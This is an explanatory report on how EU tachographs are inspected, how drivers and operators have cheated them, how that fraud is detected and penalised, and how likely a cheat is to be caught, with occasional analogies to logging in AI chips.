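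1. The officer puts a control card in the tachograph before removing the seal and leaves it there until the inspection ends. Any events that the officer's work triggers then fall within a recorded inspection.
2. The officer removes the seal and examines the part behind it, such as the sensor's mounting on the gearbox.
3. An officer who has sealing equipment and a unique mark can fit a new seal on the spot. Otherwise, an approved workshop must check and calibrate the tachograph and reseal it within seven days.
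4. The officer issues a written statement. It identifies the vehicle, the officer, the authority and the control card, and gives the numbers of the old seal and any new one the officer has fitted, with the date and time of removal.

CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants reproduce a standard form for the statement. The Commission recommends that the driver keep the statement in the vehicle, because without it, the next officer to notice that the seal number does not match the installation plaque might suspect the driver.

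### Checks at the company's premises

Inspectors who visit an operator's premises depend on files the operator has already collected. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 581/2010* requires operators to download each driver card at least every 28 days and each vehicle unit at least every 90 days. Only days with recorded activity count, so a driver's holiday does not use up the 28 days. Second-by-second speed data is exempt.

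The card and the vehicle unit store activities for longer than either interval, so an operator that misses one download can usually recover the data at the next. But some event records in the vehicle unit can disappear within 90 days. The regulation requires that downloading not lose any data, so an operator whose tachographs often record events should download more frequently.

During the year for which the operator must keep these records, it must hand them over to any authorised officer who asks.

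Inspectors choose which operators to check partly by risk rating. Directive 2006/22/EC, the Enforcement Directive, requires each member state to rate operators by the number and gravity of their past offences, and to check high-risk operators more closely and more often. An offence found at the roadside can therefore lead to a visit to the operator's offices. The directive also sets a minimum share of drivers' working days that each state must check.

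At the premises, inspectors can compare several kinds of record:

- **Driver cards and vehicle units.** Each period of driving should appear in both. Driving that appears only in the vehicle unit may mean that someone drove without a card. Driving that appears only on the card may mean that the driver also worked for another company, and those hours count towards the same limits.
- **One journey and the next.** If a truck's odometer reads more at the start of a journey than it did at the end of the previous one, some driving is missing from the files.
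- **Tachograph files and business papers.** Delivery notes, fuel invoices and payroll records give times, places and distances that do not come from the tachograph.
- **Positions and other declarations.** The positions that version 2 tachographs record at borders and loading places can also help in checks on cabotage and on the posting of drivers abroad, as the Council of the European Union notes.

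A year of files can reveal a pattern that inspectors would miss at a single stop. Suppose the driver in the example hid 112 kilometres twice a week for 45 weeks. The tachograph record would be missing 10,080 kilometres. If the truck used 30 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres, the company would have invoices for about 3,000 litres more than the recorded distance could explain. Traffic or a heavy load might explain a small difference on one trip, but a gap that large would be much harder to explain.

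Inspectors also examine how the operator manages its drivers. Operators must train drivers to use the tachograph, check regularly that they use it correctly and avoid incentives that encourage misuse. An operator is liable for its drivers' tachograph offences, although a member state may limit this liability to operators that have failed in their own duties. Inspectors can also check any tachographs and driver cards on the premises, so they need not rely only on files the operator has prepared.

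### Penalties

Each member state sets its own penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, so the same offence can carry a heavier penalty in one country than in another. But offences are graded the same way across the EU. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/403* (2016) sorts the more serious ones into three levels, and the table gives examples of each.

| Grade | Driving time on a day with a nine-hour limit | Tachograph offences |
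|---|---|---|
| Serious | From 10 hours to under 11 | Not recording the countries where the working day started and ended; putting a card in the wrong slot when two drivers share a truck |
| Very serious | From 11 hours to under 13.5 | Refusing a check; not producing the manual records and printouts of the last 56 days; not keeping company records for a year; deliberately misusing the tachograph |
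| Most serious | 13.5 hours or more | Having no approved tachograph; driving with a forged card or another person's; having a manipulation device in the vehicle; falsifying, hiding or destroying data |

Having a manipulation device in the vehicle is itself an infringement of the top grade, so an officer who finds one does not have to prove that the driver used it.

Hiding extra driving is usually a more serious offence than the driving itself. In the example, the driver drove for ten and a half hours on a day with a nine-hour limit, which is classed as a serious infringement. Unplugging the sensor is at least deliberate misuse, which is classed as very serious, and an authority could treat it as suppression of data, which is classed as most serious.

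The largest penalty for an operator may be losing its good repute, which it needs to hold a licence. Offences in all three grades can put that repute at risk. A fine for a few extra hours of driving may be smaller than the profit from them, but an operator without a licence cannot legally run its trucks.

Refusing a check and failing to keep records are both offences. Otherwise, a company could escape punishment by deleting bad records. But these offences are classed as "very serious", while falsifying data is classed as "most serious", so a company that has falsified its files might still prefer to lose them. The missing files would raise its risk rating, and inspectors might recover some of the data from driver cards and vehicle units. A regulator that relied on logs in AI chips would also have to decide how severely to punish an owner whose log was missing.

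The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Joined Cases C‑870/19 and C‑871/19* (2021) that a driver who cannot produce tachograph discs for several of the days an officer asks about has committed one infringement and should receive one penalty, however many days are missing. A state could still set a high penalty, because the ruling concerned the number of penalties rather than their size.

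### Offences committed in another country

International drivers often commit an offence in one country and meet an inspector in another. The driving-time rules have long allowed the second country to penalise the offence if no other country has already done so. But for almost three years, this power did not cover tachograph offences.

A French prosecution exposed the gap. An inspection had shown that a driver's card was not in the tachograph on several of the previous 28 days. The acts had taken place in Germany, and France's highest court asked whether France could punish them (Cunha Rodrigues, 2021, *The FO v Ministère public (Sanctions extraterritoriales) case*).

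In *Case C-906/19*, the Court of Justice ruled on 9 September 2021 that a member state could not penalise a tachograph offence committed in another member state. The power to punish offences committed abroad was in the driving-time regulation and covered only breaches of that regulation, while the duty to insert a driver card was in a separate law on tachographs. An officer could therefore penalise a driver for driving too long in another country, but not for the tachograph offence that helped hide it. The officer's country could only pass the information to the operator's home country and hope it would act.

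The Court acknowledged that this might harm road safety and working conditions, but said that any change was up to legislators. Legislators did so in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1258*, which notes that the two kinds of offence often occur together. Since 22 May 2024, authorities have been able to penalise a driver or company for either kind, even if the offence took place in another member state or outside the EU. They still cannot do so if a penalty has already been imposed.

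The new power also covers minor paperwork offences. Trans.INFO points out that an inspector can now penalise a driver for failing to record a border crossing between two other countries. In the example, the Polish officer could now penalise the driver for unplugging the sensor in Germany, whereas in 2022 the officer could have penalised only the extra driving.

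## How have tachographs been cheated, and how was it found?

Most people convicted of tachograph fraud in Britain in the 1990s had not tampered with the device. In 1998, the UK transport ministry hired Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, to look for weaknesses in the planned digital tachograph. His paper, *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, starts with the frauds already in use. It draws on a survey by the Vehicle Inspectorate, the British agency that checked trucks, of 1,060 convictions (854 of drivers and 206 of operators).

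| What the offender did | Drivers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited procedures without tampering | 68% | 71% |
| Interfered with the power supply, signal, cable or seals | 25% | 21% |
| Tampered with the tachograph itself | 5% | 7% |
| Used a remote-controlled or similar device | 5 convictions (under 1%) | 1 conviction (under 1%) |

The survey covers only people the authorities caught, so it understates the frauds that are hardest to find. Anderson thought remote-controlled devices were already becoming widespread, and that there were only six convictions because the devices were hard to find.

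"Ghosting" was a very common procedural fraud in which a company made it look as if it had more drivers than it did. In Anderson's example, a company sends one truck a day in each direction between Dundee and Southampton. The trip is about 800 kilometres and takes ten hours, which is too long for one driver to do every day, so the company needs four drivers but uses only two. They set out from opposite ends, meet at Penrith, swap trucks, put in new paper discs and drive home. Each driver has two genuine discs for the day but shows the police only one, so the driver appears to have spent every other night in Penrith.

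Other tricks were cruder. A normally honest driver who was running late might change the clock or hide a disc, which an alert officer would probably notice. More careful drivers wrote down an ambiguous starting point, such as La Hoya, the name of 17 Spanish villages, so that inspectors could not check the distance. Operators often helped drivers cheat. Anderson wrote that when inspectors ordered a dishonest operator to produce its discs and pay records, its office would "conveniently burn down".

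### Why Anderson expected detection to get harder

Supporters of the digital tachograph hoped personal driver cards would end ghosting. Anderson predicted that under the system as planned, "much fraud will become almost impossible to detect".

His main reason was the loss of detail. A paper disc carries a continuous trace of speed and distance, and an inspector could often see that a trace looked wrong without knowing which trick had produced it. The planned vehicle unit would keep detailed speeds for only 24 hours. It would also record the start and end of a journey only by region, because a keyboard for typing in town names would be expensive. Inspectors would then be unable to compare the recorded distance with the journey, which was how they caught most tampering. Anderson's example was that nobody can drive from Dundee to Southampton in 600 kilometres.

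He also had a precedent in analogue tachographs, where convictions for tampering with the supply had risen tenfold after the devices moved from a rotating mechanical cable to electrical signals. An electrical signal was easy to interrupt and restore, whereas jamming the old cable was likely to break it.

He expected criminals to copy smart cards, because the prototype cards relied on the same secret keys. He thought companies would carry on ghosting by pairing one digital truck with one analogue truck, and that operators under investigation would blame a disk crash instead of a fire. He also expected someone to alter the tachograph's program, or to build a fake tachograph that looked normal from the outside but had extra features for the driver.

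### Another person's card, or no card

The simplest procedural fraud with a digital tachograph is to drive on someone else's card. Suppose a driver spends nine hours at the wheel on their own card and another six on a friend's. Each card shows a legal day, and the vehicle unit shows two people sharing a truck. The signatures are valid, and the distance and total driving time are correct, but six of the hours are recorded under the wrong name.

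Anderson explains where the extra cards come from in a later textbook chapter, *Monitoring and Metering* (2020). Some drivers borrow them from friends who rarely need them. Others have addresses in two countries and get a card in each. The EU's linked card registers should detect duplicates, but a driver could avoid detection by leaving out a middle name in one country, and member states did not have to share their data until 2018. The registers cannot detect a borrowed card, because the card is genuine and its holder exists.

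Dutch police found several borrowed cards in the autumn of 2026. In October, a driver checked in The Hague was using another person's card and could not account for his driving and rest times. The fines could come to at least €14,000 (Transport Online, *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag*, 2026). On 18 November, police in Delfgauw found offences in 12 of the 19 trucks they checked. One owner-driver had been using his partner's card, which he called a mistake, but the police suspect fraud (Transport Online, *Eigen rijder noemt gebruik bestuurderskaart partner een vergissing, politie vermoedt fraude*, 2026).

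In an Austrian case from the same month, smart tachograph data helped police catch a driver who had used a second card. On 10 November, officers stopped an Italian-registered truck on the A12 motorway in Tyrol and noticed inconsistencies in the satellite positions on the driver card. The driver handed over a second card in another person's name and said he had used it to hide offences. The two cards together showed 128 breaches of the rules on driving and rest, according to UnserTirol24's *A12* (2026). The police seized the second card, took a deposit of several thousand euros and reported the driver to prosecutors.

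The report does not say what the inconsistencies were, but a likely explanation is that the driver's card showed a rest that began in one place and ended in another. This would happen if, for example, a driver took out their own card in Verona, drove to Innsbruck on a friend's card and then put their own card back in. The officer would have had no positions to compare on a first-generation digital tachograph.

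The truck was on international work, so it should have had a version 2 smart tachograph since August 2025. If it did, the driver cheated the current version without tampering with it.

A driver can also drive without inserting a card. The vehicle unit still records the driving and logs an event for driving without a card, but these records don't identify the driver. In November 2026, Danish police at Rødbyhavn fined the driver of a German-registered truck 108,000 kroner (about €14,500). The driver had made 16 trips without a card, and the truck had an illegal tachograph, according to Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026).

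Some drivers then fill the gap on the card with a false entry. Austrian police suspect one driver of driving without his card and later entering that time on it as rest. He had been on the road for 75 hours when they stopped him, according to Tips' *44 schwerwiegende Übertretungen und seit 75 Stunden unterwegs*. Comparing the card with the vehicle unit easily exposes this fraud, because the unit records driving during hours the card shows as rest. The fraud works only if the officer reads the card alone or the driver has since moved to another truck.

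A driver can also get rid of a bad record by destroying the card, then keep driving under the 15-day allowance for broken cards. Static electricity ruins perhaps 1% of cards a year, so prosecutors find it hard to prove intent if a driver destroys cards only occasionally. But the vehicle unit keeps its own copy of the activities, so the driver loses only the copy that is easiest to inspect at the roadside.

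### Magnets and false motion at the sensor

A magnet near the motion sensor can stop it from detecting that the gearbox is turning. The tachograph then records no speed or distance, as if the truck were parked, and it records rest if the driver selects it.

The use of magnets to cheat digital tachographs became a public scandal in the Netherlands in November 2008, two and a half years after the devices became compulsory. A union publicised the case of a member who faced dismissal for refusing to use a magnet. The union suggested that the fraud was common, but almost all the officials who spoke to de Jong for *Dutch drivers use magnets to commit digitach fraud* (2008) doubted that it was so widespread, and neither side offered figures. A strong magnet could also disrupt the truck's brakes, gearbox or engine, because they rely on the same signal as the tachograph.

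Anderson (2007), in *Does Bob Go to Jail?*, named a more elaborate fraud, the "bogus gearbox", as the latest attack on tachographs. Encryption had protected the cable between the sensor and the vehicle unit, so cheats used this device to give the genuine sensor false motion to measure. The sensor then encrypted the false count, and the vehicle unit accepted it as genuine.

The EU responded with two measures in 2009. Directive 2009/4/EC described devices for defrauding the digital tachograph as a "new threat" and required member states to look for them at the roadside and at company premises. It covered any device that "inhibits or alters the data in such ways prior to encryption", which fits both the magnet and the bogus gearbox. Regulation 1266/2009 followed a JRC study of attacks on the tachograph and called for protection against magnets and for a second, independent source of motion data.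 Vehicles registered from 2012 had to have this second source.

The British trade magazine Commercial Motor complained in 2010 that Europe was acting "belatedly". It quoted James Firth of the Freight Transport Association, who welcomed the second source but expected that a minority of drivers would always take the risk.

Some drivers still use magnets to cheat tachographs. Near Santiago de Compostela in Spain, officers stopped a truck they had just seen moving and found that its tachograph was recording rest. They first suspected a fault, then found a magnet near the gearbox. When an authorised workshop tested the truck, the tachograph recorded rest during driving with the magnet in place and worked normally without it. trans.info's *Lorry 'rested' while driving* does not say which generation of tachograph the truck had, so the case does not show whether a magnet can still defeat a device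 with a second source of motion data.

The Spanish investigators accused the company's manager as well as the driver. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, Spain has treated false tachograph data as forgery of an official document, which carries six months to three years in prison. Polish law allows three months to five years for interfering with a tachograph. An Italian court gave a sentence of just over a year to a haulier who had forced drivers to use magnets. That case and the Dutch scandal both suggest that drivers who use magnets are sometimes following orders.

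### Hidden switches and inserted devices

Other cheats interfere with the tachograph's cable or with the vehicle unit itself. In the 1990s, the most advanced method was a small device hidden in the truck's wiring. The driver could use a remote control to lower the recorded speed in steps, cut it to zero or return the tachograph to normal.

The false record could protect the driver in court. If police stopped a speeding truck but could not find the tampering device, they had trouble getting a conviction, because a sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted their radar. A false but signed log on an AI chip could protect its operator in the same way if a court trusted it more than the other evidence.

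The EU responded by requiring digital tachographs to encrypt the signal from the sensor. Cheating methods then changed, according to Shaun McKeown, a forensic vehicle examiner who worked with British police. In an article published by the Society of Operations Engineers, he said drivers used to remove a fuse or leave out the card, both of which are now easy to detect. Police were instead finding equipment that drivers controlled with a mobile phone or a hidden switch.

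The trans.info article *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine* describes a recent case in which officers stopped a truck that had been in service for less than two weeks. The driver's recorded hours looked odd, and an electrical measurement suggested that someone had altered the control unit. A workshop took the unit apart and confirmed this, and a search of the cab turned up a hidden switch. On a test drive, the switch made the tachograph record rest and zero speed while the truck was moving. The driver and the Turkish haulage company denied everything, but police had caught the same company with an identical set-up in July. The authorities seized the parts and kept the truck off the road until it was repaired.

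The switch also turned off the anti-lock brakes, stability control and adaptive cruise control, because the truck's systems treated it as stationary. Anderson described an earlier truck whose anti-lock brakes shared a circuit with the tachograph, and many drivers disabled the circuit despite the danger.

No public case seems to confirm tampering with a version 2 smart tachograph. The German truck was new enough to have one, but trucks from outside the EU may not have to carry it. The lack of cases is weak evidence that the device is secure, because version 2 has been compulsory in new vehicles only since August 2023 and the Dutch magnet scandal took more than two years to surface.

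Several other reports are too vague to show how any cheating was done. Transport Online's *Poolse vrachtwagenchauffeur betrapt op manipulatie tachograaf* (2026) says that Austrian police stopped a driver on the A10 motorway on 3 November 2026, recorded 34 offences and suspected manipulation. Tips' *58 Verstöße* describes a driver in Steyr whom police suspect of falsifying his hours over a long period. Both could be cases of borrowed cards.

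### Altered software

A vehicle unit with altered software could record driving as rest, omit the events that would normally reveal tampering, and sign the false record with its own genuine key. The record would then pass an officer's signature check.

Anderson predicted this attack in 1998, but there seems to be no dated public case of it in the EU. Security certification may have worked, and a magnet or a borrowed card may be so much cheaper that few people bother with software. Or altered software may exist that officers cannot find at the roadside. The published cases cannot show which explanation is right, because they include only the frauds that somebody found.

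The clearest evidence that software fraud is practical comes from the United States, where trucks carry electronic logging devices instead of tachographs. In November 2026, the US Department of Transportation removed 133 models from its list of permitted devices, the largest removal so far. It had found serious fraud at several suppliers, including erased driving time and falsified rest, according to Transport Online's *VS schrappen 133 elektronische tachografen* (2026).

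American suppliers have largely certified their own devices, whereas a tachograph must pass an outside security evaluation before it is sold in the EU. The American case is therefore a poor guide to how often EU tachographs run altered software. But it does show that the supplier of a log can cheat, and a supplier can falsify the records of thousands of trucks at once.

The EU has also turned to training inspectors. The skills they should learn under Implementing Regulation 2024/1886 include using special tools to analyse tachograph data and detect manipulation.

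### The people who calibrate

A corrupt workshop can produce a false record with genuine tools. In the 1990s, dishonest fitters often set tachographs to show about 90% of the true speed. On a digital tachograph, this would hide speeding and understate distance, but it would not hide driving time. A workshop can do more damage by ignoring an illegal device and sealing the tachograph as if it were sound.

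Drivers also bribed fitters to attach seals so that they could come loose without breaking. Fitters in a workshop shared its seals, so prosecutors had trouble proving which fitter was responsible.

Digital tachographs replaced some of these tricks with misuse of the workshop card. In *Monitoring and Metering*, Anderson warns that a dishonest holder can use the card to make several days of stored entries unreadable. One model also recorded a newly paired sensor with the same error code as a power cut, so an inspector who read the code could not tell a change of sensor from a routine fault.

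Britain responded by requiring mechanics to pass a criminal records check to get a workshop card. But the courts often convict the company rather than the mechanic, and the owner of a convicted company can start another. Britain has no licensing scheme for these companies. It can ban offenders from acting as directors of licensed haulage firms, but they get around the ban by putting someone else's name on the papers.

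Anderson names no particular workshop, and convictions of workshop staff with specific dates are hard to find elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a corrupt workshop signs off its own work and the driver who paid for it has no reason to complain.

### How well the prediction held up

Anderson was wrong about forged cards, or at least the designers avoided the problem. The prototype cards shared secret keys, so anyone who extracted the keys from one card could have forged any other. The final system gave each card its own key and certificate. In the Dutch and Austrian cases of 2026, the drivers seem to have used genuine cards that belonged to someone else.

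Anderson was right about mixed fleets. The change from analogue to digital took about 14 years, during which a company could run one truck of each kind and split a driver's day between a paper disc and a card. By 2008, about 20% of trucks had digital tachographs, which was more than expected. Anderson suspected that operators were switching early because the new devices were easier to cheat, but they might also have bought new trucks sooner for unrelated reasons.

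The evidence is mixed on Anderson's main prediction, that fraud would become harder to detect. Nobody has collected statistics that compare fraud on the two kinds of tachograph. Officials told Anderson that they could still spot an unrealistic journey about as well as before, but that the devices behind it had become harder to find. The forecast that fraud would be "almost impossible to detect" was therefore too strong. An inspector can often tell that a truck covered more ground than its record shows, but may still be unable to prove how the record was falsified. Anderson made this assessment of his own forecast, so it may be a little generous.

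The EU later restored some of the detail he had worried about losing. In 1998, he suggested leaving room in the tachograph for a satellite receiver, and the EU has required one in new vehicles since 2019. The recorded positions that exposed the driver in Tyrol replace the place names that drivers once wrote on their paper discs.

He also reported that experienced officers thought technology mattered less than enforcement. A change in British law supports their view. Until March 2018, officers could issue an on-the-spot fine only for an offence in progress, and foreign drivers often failed to turn up in court for older ones. Britain then allowed spot fines for offences found in the records, and the number of fines rose almost tenfold with no change to the tachograph.

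Digital signatures mattered less in court than their designers had hoped. Judges found them difficult because they appeared on printouts as long strings of characters and no approved equipment existed to check them. The police went back to an older method of copying the data onto discs, sealing the discs in evidence bags and keeping a written log of who had done what.

### What gives a cheat away

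Tachograph fraud is usually discovered because evidence from outside the tachograph contradicts its record. In Spain, officers saw a truck moving when its tachograph indicated that it wasn't. In Germany, odd hours raised suspicion, but proving the fraud required an electrical measurement and a workshop inspection. In the Netherlands in 2008, a driver disclosed the fraud.

Some countries search for such contradictions systematically. British police compare a sample of recorded journeys with the times when roadside cameras read the truck's number plate, and investigate the company more closely if the two disagree. Italian police use motorway toll records to catch speeding. Dutch inspectors prefer to visit the company and go through its delivery papers, timesheets and fuel records.

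The truck itself can also provide evidence, because its parts wear according to the distance it really travels. McKeown gives the example of a truck that should have a major service every 50,000 miles but has it after 75,000, because a third of the distance is missing from the record. A mechanic may notice that the brakes or gearbox are more worn than expected for the odometer reading. McKeown advises workshops to print the tachograph's events and faults when a truck comes in with a failed gearbox, since interference with the tachograph can also make the gearbox change down at the wrong moment.

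Contradictions within the record can also reveal cheating, and each generation of tachograph has added more data to cross-check: a second source of motion data, then satellite positions, then border crossings. These checks work best against a cheat who falsifies one source and forgets another. If a better-equipped cheat falsifies both, inspectors have to rely on evidence from outside the record.

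However, outside evidence is scattered. A driver who works between France and the Netherlands can keep the papers at a French depot, where Dutch inspectors cannot reach them. Number-plate cameras help only if someone compares their data with the tachograph's, and fuel invoices help only if someone adds up the litres. A small company that pays cash for fuel and stays off toll roads leaves fewer traces than a large one.

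Sometimes the tachograph provides outside evidence of tampering with another device. In October 2026, police in The Hague checked the tachograph of a truck carrying live animals and discovered that someone had tampered with its speed limiter, setting it to 150 kilometres an hour, according to Transport Online's *Politie ontdekt gemanipuleerde snelheidsbegrenzer bij vrachtwagen* (2026). In 1998, Anderson found that tampering with speed limiters was even more common than tampering with tachographs.

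In many trucks the speed limiter takes its speed signal from the tachograph, so the two devices are less independent than this case suggests. A driver who wants to go faster therefore has a reason to falsify the tachograph even if he doesn't want to hide his hours. Anderson called this dependence a design error, because one act of tampering could defeat both the limiter and the log.

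## How much cheating is there, and how likely is a cheat to be caught?

Nobody knows how many tachographs in the EU hold false records, because inspectors can count only the manipulation they find. The official statistics show fairly well how often officers read the records, but contain very little information on how often anyone tests whether the records are true.

Member states report their checks and the offences they find to the European Commission every two years. The latest full figures seem to be for 2021 and 2022. They appear in the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) and, in more detail, in its staff document *Social rules in road transport* (2024). States had until 30 September 2025 to send data for 2023 and 2024, but no report on those years seems to have appeared yet.

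The figures predate the version 2 smart tachograph and the 56-day record. Only 2% of the vehicles that officers stopped had a smart tachograph, according to the national returns. Several countries reported none, so they may have counted their smart tachographs as ordinary digital ones.

### What inspectors checked and what they found

| | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Working days checked | 108.9 million | 111.7 million |
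| Share of all working days | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Vehicles stopped at the roadside | 4.11 million | 3.56 million |
| Companies inspected | 58,300 | 84,128 |
| Offences found | 2.25 million | 3.03 million |
| Offences per 100 days checked at the roadside | 1.82 | 2.11 |
| Offences per 100 days checked at company premises | 2.59 | 3.81 |
| Officers trained to analyse digital records | 20,058 | 17,081 |
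| Units of equipment for analysing them | 13,031 | 8,336 |

Each state must check at least 3% of the days its drivers work. The EU figure is above that minimum but down from 6.3% in 2015–2016. Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia missed the minimum in 2021–2022, while Romania checked 21.3%.

A checked day is a day whose record an officer has looked at, and one check covers many days. Roadside officers checked 72.4 million days for 3.75 million drivers, or about 19 days per driver. Inspectors at company premises checked 39.3 million days for 582,218 drivers, or about 68 days per driver.

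Roadside checks account for 65% of checked days in these totals, but the Commission reports 53%. Its figure matches the plain average of the 27 national shares, which gives Malta, with one inspector, the same weight as Germany. The 4.7% in the table may have the same flaw, because it also matches the plain average of the national percentages.

The Commission concludes that premises checks are more efficient than roadside checks because they find more offences per day checked. The breakdown of offences shows that part of the difference comes from missing paperwork.

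| Type of offence | Roadside | Premises | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| Rest periods | 24% | 15% | 19% |
| Driving time | 19% | 9% | 14% |
| Missing records of driving time | 19% | 35% | 27% |
| Recording equipment | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Missing records of other work | 12% | 8% | 10% |

Excluding missing records of driving time, checks at premises still find more offences, about 2.5 per 100 days compared with 1.7 at the roadside. But these figures don't account for how many inspector hours each kind of check takes, and inspectors often choose companies because they already suspect them. The comparison is therefore a weak guide to where an extra inspector would do the most good.

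Offence rates differ too much between countries to reflect drivers' behaviour alone. Inspectors found 0.18 offences per 100 days checked in Romania and 11.80 in the Netherlands, about 65 times as many. Romania reported that its 366 inspectors had no equipment for analysing tachograph data. Latvia's rate of 0.08 is the lowest in the EU, but it seems to include the days checked at premises but none of the offences found there. In Slovenia, the roadside rate rose from 2.69 to 44.67 in two years.

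### How often a driver is stopped

The official figures allow a rough estimate of the odds. The reporting form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026) requires each state to calculate its total working days by multiplying the days a driver works by the number of registered vehicles. This in effect assumes one driver per vehicle. The 2021–2022 figures used the same two quantities.

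If 111.7 million days are 4.7% of the total, drivers worked about 1.19 billion days a year. Assuming each driver works 230 days a year, that makes 5.2 million drivers, and the same number of vehicles if each has one driver. Roadside officers checked about 1.87 million drivers a year, so they stopped the average driver about once every 2.8 years.

This figure is rough, partly because the 4.7% is uncertain. With the six million vehicles that had tachographs in 2010, the interval would be 3.2 years. It would also be longer for drivers who share a truck in shifts. Checking rates vary widely between countries, and Romania checked a share of working days 30 times as large as Ireland's.

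Premises checks reach far fewer drivers. Inspectors looked at the files of about 291,000 drivers a year, so the average driver's files would be checked once every 18 years. A company with many drivers can expect visits more often than that, because one inspection can cover several of its drivers.

If a driver cheats on a single day, there is roughly a 1 in 21 chance that anyone will check that day's record. If the driver cheats every week, almost any stop will cover several false days, so getting caught depends mainly on whether the officer recognises them as false.

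### Is it worth buying a manipulation device?

Let q be the chance that a roadside stop exposes a manipulated tachograph. The expected fine per year is then the chance of a stop (about 0.36), times q, times the fine. The example fine here is about €14,500, which Danish police recently imposed on a driver with an illegal tachograph.

No official source gives a value for q, but Dutch inspections offer a clue. In trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation*, an inspector at the Dutch transport inspectorate (ILT) says that 5% to 30% of inspections find manipulation. The rate falls when cheats adopt a new method and rises again once inspectors learn to detect it.

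If the true share of manipulated tachographs among the inspected trucks stays the same, inspectors at the low point find only a sixth of what they find at the high point. They probably miss some even at the high point, so q would be below 0.17 while a method is new. These inspectors specialize in finding manipulation, and an ordinary patrol would presumably do worse.

The table compares a device that most officers would miss (q = 0.1) with one they would find half the time (q = 0.5).

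| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until a stop exposes the device | 28 years | 5.5 years |
| Expected fine per year | €520 | €2,600 |
| Expected fine plus a third of the device's price | €1,520 | €3,600 |
| Fine needed to cancel out a gain of €10,000 a year | €280,000 | €55,000 |

According to the ILT, a manipulation device usually costs around €3,000. The expected yearly fine is lower than that in both columns. If the device lasts three years and the truck works 45 weeks a year, cheating pays once it brings in about €34 a week at q = 0.1, or €80 a week at q = 0.5. One extra delivery a week could easily be worth more. The €10,000 in the last row is invented, but the ILT's senior inspector says companies earn much more from a device than it costs them.

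Besides being fined, an operator can lose its licence, and some countries send offenders to prison. A company with a lot to lose may therefore be right to stay honest even at q = 0.1. But a company that makes its drivers cheat may keep the profit while the driver pays the fine.

Doubling q, the chance that stopping a cheat exposes the cheating, raises the expected fine as much as doubling the number of stops, which would mean checking another 1.87 million drivers a year. Better detection is therefore valuable, but few officers get specialist training in it. ROADPOL, a network of European traffic police forces, trained 17 officers from 11 countries in a recent course on smart tachograph fraud. By comparison, 17,081 officers across the EU had training in analysing digital records.

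### Reading a record and testing whether it is true

The 4.7% figure measures how often inspectors read the records. To check whether a record is true, they need evidence from outside the tachograph, and the EU publishes no figure for how often they look for it.

Occasional checks of accurate tachograph records are enough to catch many offenders. About half of all offences found in 2021–2022, or more than 1.5 million, concerned breaks, rest periods or driving time, and inspectors mostly find these because the tachograph has recorded them correctly. Some offenders may have misunderstood the rules or run into traffic, and others may have bet that nobody would check.

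Reading records is much less effective against a driver who falsifies them well. Frequent reading can even make such a driver look compliant, because a false record that shows no offences counts as clean. Remote early detection could make this worse, because an officer who can pick out trucks with suspicious events will wave through the rest. A device that hides the driving and also prevents the tachograph from recording events lowers both the chance of a stop and the chance of discovery.

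The statistics will soon improve in some respects. From the 2027–2028 reporting period, states will have to report:

- how many checks found no offence (known as clean checks);
- how many checks they made because of a company's risk rating;
- how many remote readers they have.

The new form has no entry for workshop tests or for comparisons with outside evidence, so it will still be impossible to tell how often inspectors check whether a record is true.

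Some authorities systematically compare tachograph files with other data. In 2019, the ILT began using software to check the files against other information it held about the same companies. One of its advisers said the method was affordable and suited large volumes of data. The ILT also tries to take down or disrupt online shops that sell manipulated tachographs, although its senior inspector said only that this worked "at least in the short term".

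An AI chip regulator's statistics could have the same problem. If the regulator reported that it had read the logs of 5% of all chips, the public would still not know how many of those logs it had tested.

### How many tachographs are manipulated?

The most regular counts come from ROADPOL's truck and bus campaigns, in which police in many countries check vehicles during the same week. ROADPOL published the results for October 2020 and February 2021 together (ROADPOL, 2021) and those for May 2021 separately (ROADPOL, 2021). The later figures come from trans.info's *Roadpol* (2022) and ROADPOL's *2341 Truck Courses Interrupted Due To Gross Violations* (2023).

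| Campaign | Trucks checked | Manipulated digital tachographs found | Per 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 206,304 | 321 | 1.6 |
| February 2021 | 240,924 | 796 | 3.3 |
| May 2021 | 187,308 | 359 | 1.9 |
| February 2022 | 210,365 | 537 | 2.6 |
| February 2023 | 121,933 | 468 | 3.8 |

The rates are slightly too high if some of the manipulated tachographs were in buses, which the campaigns also checked.

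After the February 2021 campaign, ROADPOL announced that manipulation was clearly on the rise. Three months later the rate had fallen by about 40%, yet its spokesman again said that manipulation was growing every year. He repeated this in 2022 and 2023. The rate did more than double between the first campaign in the table and the last, but the participating countries changed (18 took part in May 2021 and 24 in February 2023), and the way they chose trucks may have changed too. A few police forces with good specialists could change the total by themselves.

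During ROADPOL's February 2024 campaign, police in 29 countries checked 248,498 trucks. ROADPOL (2024) reported deliberate manipulation "in isolated cases" but gave no count. More recently, a ROADPOL trainer said in Pluton Logistics' *Frederic Martin, ROADPOL – Driving with Another Driver’s Card Remains a Very “Popular” Offense* that there were now far fewer manipulated tachographs. This could mean that version 2 has made manipulation harder and that cheats have gone back to borrowed cards, or that the remaining devices are harder to find.

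Other sources give much higher rates. In the Commission's figures for 2021–2022, manipulation and misuse made up 6% of roadside offences, or about 92,000. That is 2.6 offences for every 100 vehicles stopped, at least six times the rate in any ROADPOL campaign. The Dutch range of 5% to 30% is higher still.

Much of this gap probably comes from differences in what was counted and which trucks were checked. The Commission's category includes misuse, which need not involve tampering, and one vehicle can account for several offences. Dutch inspectors may also choose trucks they already suspect. If so, their 30% figure would greatly overstate the rate among all trucks.

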